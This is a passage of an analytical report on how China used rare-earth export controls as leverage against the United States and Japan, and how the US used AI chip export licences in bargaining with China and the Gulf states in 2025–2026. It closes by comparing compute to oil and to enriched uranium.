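Washington also lifted the software restrictions and dropped the 100 per cent tariff. But it had imposed or threatened both in response to China's mineral controls, so giving them up only returned China to its earlier position.

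Much of the Busan agreement had causes other than the rare-earth controls. Trump halved a 20 per cent tariff connected to fentanyl after China promised to act against the drug's ingredients. Both sides suspended port fees on each other's ships, and China agreed to buy American soybeans. The largest tariff cut had come in Geneva in May, before most factories ran short of magnets. Falling share prices and the cost to American importers of a 145 per cent tariff explain much of that cut. Powerful American companies also lobbied for Washington's chip licences of 2025.

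The rare-earth controls may have influenced Washington mainly by deterring it from acting against China. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the US had shelved sanctions on China's state security ministry over hacking to avoid endangering the trade truce. This effect is hard to measure, since officials who fear retaliation may never propose a policy.

The delay to the blacklist rule alone gave China more than it gained in 2010, when its halt in shipments hastened a decision that Japan had already made. Washington could postpone the month-old rule with little harm to itself, while its carmakers stood to lose whole production lines. This fits the limit that Clayton and colleagues put on what a supplier can demand.

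Neither side has made the exchange permanent. The two governments extended the truce only briefly in September 2026, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials were by then saying rare-earth deliveries had fallen short of what China promised. On 9 November China extended the suspension of the October regime until 10 January 2027. The separate suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales runs until 27 January, Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. The Shenzhen summit in November produced no new agreement on rare earths, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

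### How China divided its exports after Busan

Evenett used Chinese customs figures to compare magnet exports in the six months after Busan, November 2025 to April 2026, with exports in the same months of each of the four previous years. Using the same months removes seasonal swings. China exported 33,200 tons of magnets after Busan, above the normal range of 25,800 to 28,300 tons set by the earlier years.

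| Buyer | Magnets from China, Nov 2025 to Apr 2026 (tons) | Compared with four-year average |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 14,100 | +36% |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 4,590 | +22% |
| South Korea | 3,690 | +29% |
| United States | 3,060 | −9% |
| Japan | 1,400 | +50% |
| United Kingdom | 314 | −4% |
| World | 33,200 | +25% |

The United States had negotiated the agreement, but it was the only one of these buyers whose magnet deliveries fell below their earlier range. The contrast was sharper for the metals. American purchases of mixed and alloyed rare earths were 60 per cent below average, and China shipped the United States no yttrium metal. Over the same months, China's worldwide exports of dysprosium metal rose almost fivefold, to 11.6 tons.

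Evenett sees signs of "divide and rule" in this pattern and suggests that China may have been punishing the United States for the trade war. The magnet figures alone are weak evidence for that. Deliveries to the United States were only 4 per cent below their previous minimum, and American firms may have found other suppliers or imported finished motors instead. Europe's record purchases may partly have been restocking after the 2025 shortages. Evenett also had no data on refused licences. But the table implies that China's magnet exports to the rest of the world rose by about 30 per cent, so a general shortage cannot explain the American decline.

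Exports stayed high after April. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that magnet exports set a record in the first half of 2026, flowing freely to most countries but not to the United States or Japan. Evenett had found no support for claims that China had cut off Japanese buyers. The two accounts differ because they cover different goods and months.

### The restrictions on Japan from January 2026

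On 7 November 2025 Sanae Takaichi, who had become prime minister the month before, told the Japanese parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Under Japanese law, such a threat can justify using force to support an ally. China demanded that she retract the remark, and it restricted tourism and seafood imports.

On 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of any dual-use item that could strengthen Japan's armed forces. It did not say which items the ban covered (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). By the end of June it had also barred 40 named Japanese organisations from receiving dual-use goods. They included the National Institute for Defense Studies and subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

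Chinese trade data showed no exports to Japan of dysprosium, terbium, or unmixed yttrium or scandium from January onwards. A few months without recorded exports would prove little because, as Evenett warns, these metals ship in irregular batches. For one of them, China had recorded no exports to any country in more than a third of months since 2021.

Figures for longer periods are stronger evidence. In the first half of 2026 Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium materials from all countries, 82 per cent less than before the restrictions, and 204 tons of yttrium, 74 per cent less. These figures come from Japanese finance ministry statistics that Nikkei published and Global Times relayed in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026).

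China's exports of yttrium oxide, which protects the inside of chipmaking machines and jet engines, show that it singled out Japan. China sent Japan 18 tons between January and September 2026, down from 887 tons a year earlier, while its exports to the whole world fell by only 26 per cent, to 934 tons. The Japanese news agency Kyodo compiled these numbers from Chinese customs data, and Sputnik's Chinese-language *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026) repeated them. They imply that China's exports to all other countries rose from about 375 tons to 916, so China evidently had plenty of yttrium oxide to sell.

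Evenett's study missed most of this because it left out oxides and compounds, and because the six months it covered began two months before the restrictions. It found normal sales of dysprosium metal to Japan, which must have taken place in November and December if Kyodo is right that they stopped in January. Bloomberg dated the last shipment to October, which does not fit Evenett's figures. Chinese magnets kept reaching Japan until the spring, but Japan has a large magnet industry of its own, which needs dysprosium and terbium more than it needs Chinese magnets.

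| 2026 | Magnets from China to Japan | Tungsten from China to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| January to February | No clear fall | Exports of several forms stop |
| May | 35% below April | Those forms still at zero |
| July | 111 tons, 52% below July 2025 | Tungsten carbide at zero for a sixth month |
| August | 212 tons, 17% below August 2025 | Unwrought tungsten down 95% |

Tungsten is a very hard metal that carmakers need for cutting tools. The July figures come from News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*, which also reports that China's magnet exports to the world fell by only 3.6 per cent that month. The August figures come from China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Magnet exports partly recovered in August, which shows how much the trade varies from month to month, but exports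 of rare-earth compounds were still down by 48 per cent.

Chinese light rare earths continued to arrive with little disruption, and China resumed gallium exports to Japan after four months. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) links the resumption to civilian demand.

### How much it hurt Japan

*Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in The Straits Times, describes the restrictions as milder than those of 2010 and suggests that China was trying to hurt particular industries without provoking the United States. But the 2010 halt lasted about two months, while the new restrictions had lasted eleven by December 2026. Stocks that would have carried a factory through the 2010 halt could run out under the new restrictions.

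*Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) reports that by July companies were telling investors about shortages that had begun to affect the wider economy. A large maker of electronic parts told Kyodo that it was using stockpiles to keep production going. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan would run out of yttrium within months, which the government denied. Most of these accounts describe companies using up their reserves rather than closing factories as the carmaker Suzuki had in 2025.

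Japanese firms made up for part of the shortage. Sumitomo Electric and Mitsubishi Materials made more of their tungsten from scrap, which already supplied about 70 per cent of Mitsubishi Materials' needs. Japan also seems to have found yttrium elsewhere. It imported 204 tons in six months, while China sent it only 18 tons of yttrium oxide in nine months. If the two countries' statistics cover the same goods, at least nine-tenths of those imports came from other countries. Some of that may have been Chinese yttrium re-exported by those countries, like the rare earths that reached Japan through Vietnam and Laos after 2010.

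This kind of trade had become more dangerous by May 2026, when Chinese authorities detained two Japanese employees of the Fuji Electric group and accused them of trying to take rare-earth products out of the country.

Japan's government looked for help abroad. It joined a G7 pledge to take no more than 60 per cent of rare earths from any one country by 2030, and in October it agreed to cooperate with Germany on critical minerals, as Japan Today's *Japan, Germany leaders target closer ties on critical minerals* reported. It also asked the United States to raise the yttrium shortage with China, according to the Financial Times. Kyodo reported that the Trump administration had asked China to increase exports to both Japan and the United States.

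### Whether Japan changed its position on Taiwan

Japan had not changed its position by December 2026, and Takaichi refused to retract her 2025 remarks. On 19 November, at the end of the Shenzhen summit, she said there had been "no change whatsoever" in Japan's 1972 position that it understood and respected China's claim to Taiwan, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026).

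She did decline to say whether Japan would intervene in a war over Taiwan, calling the question hypothetical. This was more cautious than her original answer, but she had already promised to avoid specific scenarios a few days after that answer, almost two months before the mineral restrictions. Her tone towards China softened somewhat. In June a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that she did not want to meet Xi. Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines* reports that in Shenzhen she thanked him for the invitation and called for better communication. They shook hands twice but held no talks.

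Japanese businesses wanted a settlement. Sumitomo Electric's chairman said in June that talks would be necessary if the situation continued, and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry sent a delegation to Beijing. As in the oil crisis of 1973, company lobbying had not changed government policy. Takaichi's party had won a large majority in February 2026, a month after the restrictions began, so the dispute had done her little harm with voters.

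China's stated aims gave Japan little reason to concede. On 21 October Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons (Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026)). A retraction by Takaichi would not satisfy this policy of denial, and Japan's defence companies could still be left without dysprosium.

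China also asked much more of Japan than it had of the United States. The United States postponed a technical rule, but Japan would have had to back down publicly on a matter its prime minister had linked to national survival. Even much heavier damage to Japanese industry might not have persuaded Japan to do that.

CSIS regards the restrictions as a warning to other countries as well. A government that depends on Chinese minerals may decide to say less about Taiwan or to stay out of a war over it. This could be the most valuable effect for China. But governments rarely explain why they keep quiet, so the public record would not show such a success elsewhere, even though it shows the failure with Takaichi.

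### How long the leverage may last

Evenett argues that China still has leverage, because it suspended the October controls rather than abolishing them and can change the supply to any buyer at short notice. Separation plants elsewhere are slow to build, and China restricts exports of processing technology. In 2024 Japan bought 63 per cent of its imported rare-earth metals from China and about 32 per cent from Vietnam, but CSIS notes that Vietnam's industry is closely tied to China's. Vietnam sent all the rare-earth oxides it produced in 2022 to China for processing.

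Low prices could also protect China's position. Record Chinese exports could push prices low enough to bankrupt the new producers, as the last price collapse bankrupted Molycorp. Buyers who feel their supply is safe may stop paying for alternatives. Europe had received more Chinese magnets than ever.

Other governments have begun to protect new producers from a price collapse. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, a price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. That was nearly twice the Chinese price at the time. Japan invested in a French separation plant that is meant to meet about a fifth of Japan's demand for dysprosium and terbium.

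| Project or target | Expected contribution | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | First dysprosium and terbium separated commercially outside China | Began in 2025 |
| Caremag, France | About a fifth of Japan's dysprosium and terbium | Planned for late 2026 |
| Minamitorishima seabed, Japan | Full-scale mining test | February 2027 |
| Iluka refinery, Australia | Light and heavy rare-earth oxides | Planned for 2027 |
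| MP Materials' second magnet plant, United States | 10,000 tons of magnets a year, together with its first plant | Start planned for 2028 |
| G7 target | No more than 60% from one country | 2030 |

Companies and governments have announced these dates, but mining projects often run late. The Japanese seabed project is the least certain. A mission has brought up samples containing yttrium from 6 kilometres down, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test rare earth mining 6km underwater in February 2027* (2026), but nobody has shown that mining at that depth is profitable.

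If MP Materials reaches 10,000 tons a year, it will make more magnets than the roughly 6,700 tons a year that the United States normally bought directly from China, though the United States also imports many magnets inside motors and other products. If importers cut China's share of their processed rare earths from about 90 to 60 per cent, as the G7 intends, the cost multiplier at an elasticity of 2 would fall from 10 to 2.5. Importers could reach that share around 2030 for ordinary neodymium magnets, but probably later for dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, because few of the new mines contain much of them.

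China has therefore used up some of its future leverage, though it will still have a good deal for several years. The controls of April and October 2025 probably reduced that leverage more than the restrictions on Japan did, because they threatened every importer at once. A European carmaker could see the restrictions on Japan as part of a quarrel about Taiwan, but in 2025 it had waited for the same licences as everyone else.

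## AI chips in bargaining between states, 2025 and 2026

Until January 2025 the United States used chip controls to deny China computing power rather than to win concessions. President Trump's second administration kept Nvidia's newest chips off limits to China but began to license older ones, first the H20 and then the much faster H200. It also offered large numbers of chips to Gulf states that promised to invest in America. In November 2026 it moved back towards the earlier policy of denial.

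### From fixed caps to separate deals

The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have left little to bargain over, because it fixed each country's access in advance. After the Commerce Department decided that May not to enforce it, the Gulf states each had to negotiate for chips, because a 2023 rule still required licences for sales to them. That rule did not cover Malaysia and Singapore, which could keep buying without a licence.

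The department took another eighteen months to formally repeal the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied.

### The H20 and the H200

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to rare earths, saying that Washington had put the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets". A month earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that the two governments were not exchanging chips for rare earths. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump in person, arguing that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Rare earths and Huang's lobbying probably both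 influenced the reversal, which gave China only a chip it had been able to buy in March.

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. This was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, the administration avoided this problem by arranging for Nvidia to bring the chips to the United States first, where the government could charge a 25 per cent import tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

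The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. It covers chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter can send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

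None of these conditions required anything of the Chinese government. The United States stood to collect revenue, and supporters of the sales hoped for a larger benefit later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes their position as a bet that China's dependence on American chips will turn into strategic leverage.

### Why a reluctant buyer is hard to pressure

China's government tried to avoid that dependence. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government relented on H20 sales, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip contained a hidden means of access. Officials then urged companies not to buy it. In September, according to the Financial Times, they told the biggest internet firms to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October.

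The H200 met the same resistance. By July 2026 Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that month that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). American paperwork does not explain the delay very well, since Kessler had reportedly pressed staff to approve the sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

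In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. American policy was still to refuse licences by default for Chinese companies' sites abroad. The two governments' conditions therefore left few places to put the chips other than Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China.

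Hirschman measured dependence by what a country would lose if trade stopped. Suppose H200s are worth $10 billion more to Chinese companies than the next best chips, but the Chinese government thinks buying them would set back Huawei and SMIC by $8 billion. By its estimate, a cutoff would cost China $2 billion, so Washington cannot ask for more than that in return for continued sales. If the government instead put the setback at $12 billion, it would welcome a cutoff, and Washington would have to offer something to get China to buy.

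Chinese AI companies plainly wanted the chips, and Washington could coerce firms more easily than a government. By requiring import licences, Beijing took the decision to buy away from the companies. It also gained import approvals to trade for concessions, since Nvidia wanted the sales and the US Treasury wanted its 25 per cent cut.

Beijing probably exaggerated its indifference to American chips, as any buyer has reason to do. It kept them out of many data centres at home while Chinese companies rented the same chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rentals and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Renting let Chinese developers use American hardware while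 Huawei kept most of its home market. The United States therefore had more power over China through data centres in Malaysia than through the H200 chips it was trying to sell in Shenzhen.

### The tightening of November 2026

The administration acted against those data centres during a scandal. Republicans had lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. The following week Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, did not draft the rule, and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)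 attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The rule deals with a gap in export law, which governs the movement of goods. A Chinese company that rents a processor in Malaysia never receives it, so earlier rules mostly didn't cover such rentals. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

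That threshold equals about 760 H100s, a little over a third of the computing power in the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule also applies when an operator that bought chips for other customers later switches them to Chinese ones. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences. Stan (2026) points out in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. That exemption covers a good deal of what Chinese internet companies do.

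The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters can still send chips to their own sites there if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Department threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and blacklisting, using coercion against third countries to enforce the denial of chips to China.

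The November rule also leaves chip foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to overturn the presumption, in place since January 2025, that an advanced chip is restricted, according to Morrison Foerster. Their options depend on where the chip's designer or its parent company has its headquarters. This makes it harder for Huawei to get TSMC processors through another company, as it did through Sophgo.

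A week later the department put Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send these firms any item covered by American export law, and officials will normally refuse it. The government cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025, so the listing came too late to prevent most of what they suspected.

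On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the latest quarter (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Those sales would amount to roughly 90,000 H200s at about $27,000 each, the price Reuters had reported for Chinese customers. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government had not withdrawn the licences, and on 2 December Rhodium Group still treated their withdrawal as hypothetical.

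How much the rule hurts China depends on enforcement. The Institute for Progress estimates that China would lose nearly 40 per cent of its expected advanced compute if the United States completely stopped both rentals and smuggling. For a loss of that size, the formula for the cost of a cutoff gives a multiplier of about 1.6 at an elasticity of 2. The multiplier would be higher if Chinese factories could not expand to fill the gap. An importer that lost Chinese rare-earth processing would face a multiplier of 10.

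### The Shenzhen summit and the truce

The November rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. A government seeking a concession for the rule would have delayed it until after the meeting. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Trump wanted Xi to buy more farm goods, ease access to rare earths and release two detained Americans. But Washington did not publicly offer to soften the chip rule in exchange for any of these.

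The meeting settled very little. According to China's foreign ministry, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a framework they had already unveiled in May. In its account, the ministry gave no details or timetable and did not mention chips, rare earths or the truce. Officials had held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but that meeting followed from the May summit.

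China had also kept its earlier promises selectively. It was on course to buy the soybeans it had pledged for 2026 but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to fulfill its promises in stages. This leaves a country something to withhold if the other side imposes new restrictions.

Two days before the summit, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the remote-access rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers end as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension by two months (Xinhua's *China continues suspending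 part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). The ban on sales to American military users remained in force (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

In early December the trade truce was still in force, but several deadlines were close together.

| Date in 2027 | What expires or falls due |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The trade truce, and China's suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls |
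| 19 January | Public comments on the American chip rule |
| 27 January | China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban |
| 17 February | Licences for data centres that already served Chinese customers |

Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Florida in December, where analysts thought they might extend the truce.

Some American observers linked China's restraint to Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia reinstated in late November after lobbying by Trump. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Trump's support for Huang reassured Beijing about future chip sales. But China had probably planned the extension before Huang returned. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said China was being patient while different American agencies decided what they wanted. Xi also faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and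 would like a quiet year before it.

China has retaliated during the truce. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone parts bound for the United States, among other measures, in response to restrictions by two American agencies (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026)). The calm of late November is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has accepted the chip rule. Existing data centres do not need licences until 17 February, and China must decide before then whether to renew the truce and the mineral suspension.

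### What the Gulf states gave for chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, want American chips and cannot make their own. That gives Washington more leverage over them than over China.

The clearest change of conduct came before the 2025 deals. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. Under pressure from American officials, who had extended the licence requirement to the Gulf in October 2023, it began to remove the Chinese hardware and by February 2024 had given up its Chinese investments. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. The break was less complete than it looked, because another Abu Dhabi investor, Lunate, reportedly took over the fund that held those investments. The United States had achieved even less with fighter aircraft. In 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35s,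 partly over conditions connected with Huawei's place in its mobile networks, although replacing a national phone network was a far larger request than replacing one company's servers.

In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. That yearly limit would be ten times the diffusion rule's standard cap for three years. In return the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to tighten its rules against chip diversion. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

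Those pledges are hard to believe in full. Investing $1.4 trillion over ten years would take about a quarter of the UAE's output each year, and its state funds would have invested a lot of money in America anyway. Washington seems to have had doubts too. According to the Wall Street Journal, Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled before the chips shipped, and Bloomberg reported the first licences under the deal only in October 2025. Holding back the licences apparently got the UAE to make firmer investment plans, which was a real but modest use of leverage.

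Another payment may have had nothing to do with public policy. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that an Emirati fund had used a Trump family company's cryptocurrency for a $2 billion investment, two weeks before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was a condition of the other.

Saudi Arabia changed little in return for American AI chips. In November 2025 its crown prince raised an investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion, close to the kingdom's annual economic output. The head of Humain, the state-backed AI company, said it would not buy Huawei equipment, but Humain was only six months old and so had no Chinese systems to give up. Trump had also pressed the kingdom to recognise Israel. The crown prince said there must first be a path to a Palestinian state, and the United States approved the chips without getting recognition.

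That approval allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. Further purchases need further licences, and the November 2026 rule kept that requirement for both countries. The United States can therefore keep setting conditions on their conduct as long as they want newer chips than they already have.

### What Pax Silica members promised

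Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, and India signed in February. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, attended the first meeting but did not sign there.

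The signatories said they would reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" and look for joint investments. The declaration contains no quotas, deadlines or penalties, so a member would find it difficult to break. The members' most important controls are also older than the group. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, as did the Netherlands, which is outside the group.

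American chips were one attraction of the group, though perhaps not the main one. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the effort, told Seth (2026) after a summit of the group in June 2026 that China's mineral controls had "put on alert" the allies (*Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths*). If Helberg is right, China's use of its own leverage gave the allies much of their reason to join.

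Membership did not guarantee access to chips either. Singapore signed the declaration in December 2025, and eleven months later the United States named it as a diversion risk and required licences to export chips there. Washington evidently did not take the signature as proof that Singapore would police its data centres. The licence requirement gives Singapore a more specific reason to police them than the declaration did.

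### Governments and their own companies

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI company that develops the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order from June created a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) considers the Anthropic withdrawal alongside the executive order and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

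Anthropic owned the models and had customers for them, but when the government objected, the Commerce Department used a legal power to take them off the market for nineteen days. Edward Heath, by contrast, could not make BP and Shell favour Britain in 1973.

Companies still influence how the government uses that power. Nvidia lobbied for the H20 and H200 licences and got both. Rhodium Group also cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control bureau. According to those reports, the listing then stalled for months, although Bessent wanted it.

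The government can stop a sale, but an export licence does not oblige a company to sell. When Nvidia halted its H200 shipments in November 2026, the licences Washington had granted were still valid. If Trump had wanted to offer Xi more H200s in Shenzhen two days later, he would first have had to persuade Nvidia to ship them.

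## Where compute resembles oil, uranium and rare earths, and where it does not

The prologue to the Pax Silica declaration likens compute to the oil and steel of the last century. Other writers compare AI chips to enriched uranium, or data-centre contracts to oil concessions. People who think of chips as oil want to secure the supply, while people who think of them as uranium want to know where every chip is. Both have a point, but unlike oil, a chip keeps working for years after its supplier stops delivering, which changes what a government can gain by withholding chips.

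### Compute as oil

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that compute is valuable, scarce, concentrated and possible to control, as oil was. By its figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 per cent. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chips, and TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. For comparison, the United States pumped 63 per cent of the world's oil in 1940, when it cut Japan's supply in stages.

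China's share may be even smaller than IAPS thought. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. This figure covers only chips that Chinese companies own, so it excludes the compute they rent abroad.

The American position is weaker than the 75 per cent suggests. In 1940 the oil wells were in Texas and California, under American law. Today the data centres are in the United States, but their chips come from Taiwan. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly AI survey, calls the hardware supply chain fragile because a single Taiwanese foundry makes the chips for almost all of this computing power. An earthquake or a blockade there would cut off the supply of chips to the United States and everyone else.

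As evidence that compute is scarce, IAPS notes that Nvidia's flagship processor costs three times as much, after inflation, as the flagship of five years earlier. But the newer processor does far more work, and the price of computation has fallen. IAPS has better evidence on control, citing the Allies' advantage in oil during the Second World War, the 1941 embargo on Japan and the American chip controls. These cases show that a government can withhold oil or chips, but not that it will get anything in return, since Japan went to war rather than concede.

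CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* is more cautious. It notes that compute has no "single geographic capture point" and depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. It concludes that nobody can dominate compute the way embargoes once dominated oil, and that any pressure will be more limited and conditional.

Chips are easier to withhold than oil because chipmaking has several chokepoints, and each stage depends on the others. If three countries each supply a third of a buyer's oil and one of them stops, the buyer still has two-thirds, so an embargo fails unless nearly every exporter joins it. But if one country makes all the lithography machines, another all the processors and a third all the memory, any one of them can halt chip production. This also means that no single government controls the whole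 supply, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each run a stage that the United States needs too.

CSIS is more persuasive about the Gulf. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasters expected that share to triple by 2028. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have cheap energy, capital and few planning obstacles. If American companies move much of their compute there, the United States will depend on the Gulf for power and sites, and the Gulf will depend on the United States for chips. The data centres would also face the same dangers as oil installations. In 2019 drones hit two Saudi processing plants and disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production. In 2024 damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

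### Chips as enriched uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI compute to uranium in an appendix. A plant enriches uranium to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and inspectors could monitor them. Chips may even be easier to control, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

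In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, urge governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Under their proposal, a seller would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale and relocation. Officials would inspect data centres, install tamper-evident cameras and check that owners had destroyed the chips they wrote off.

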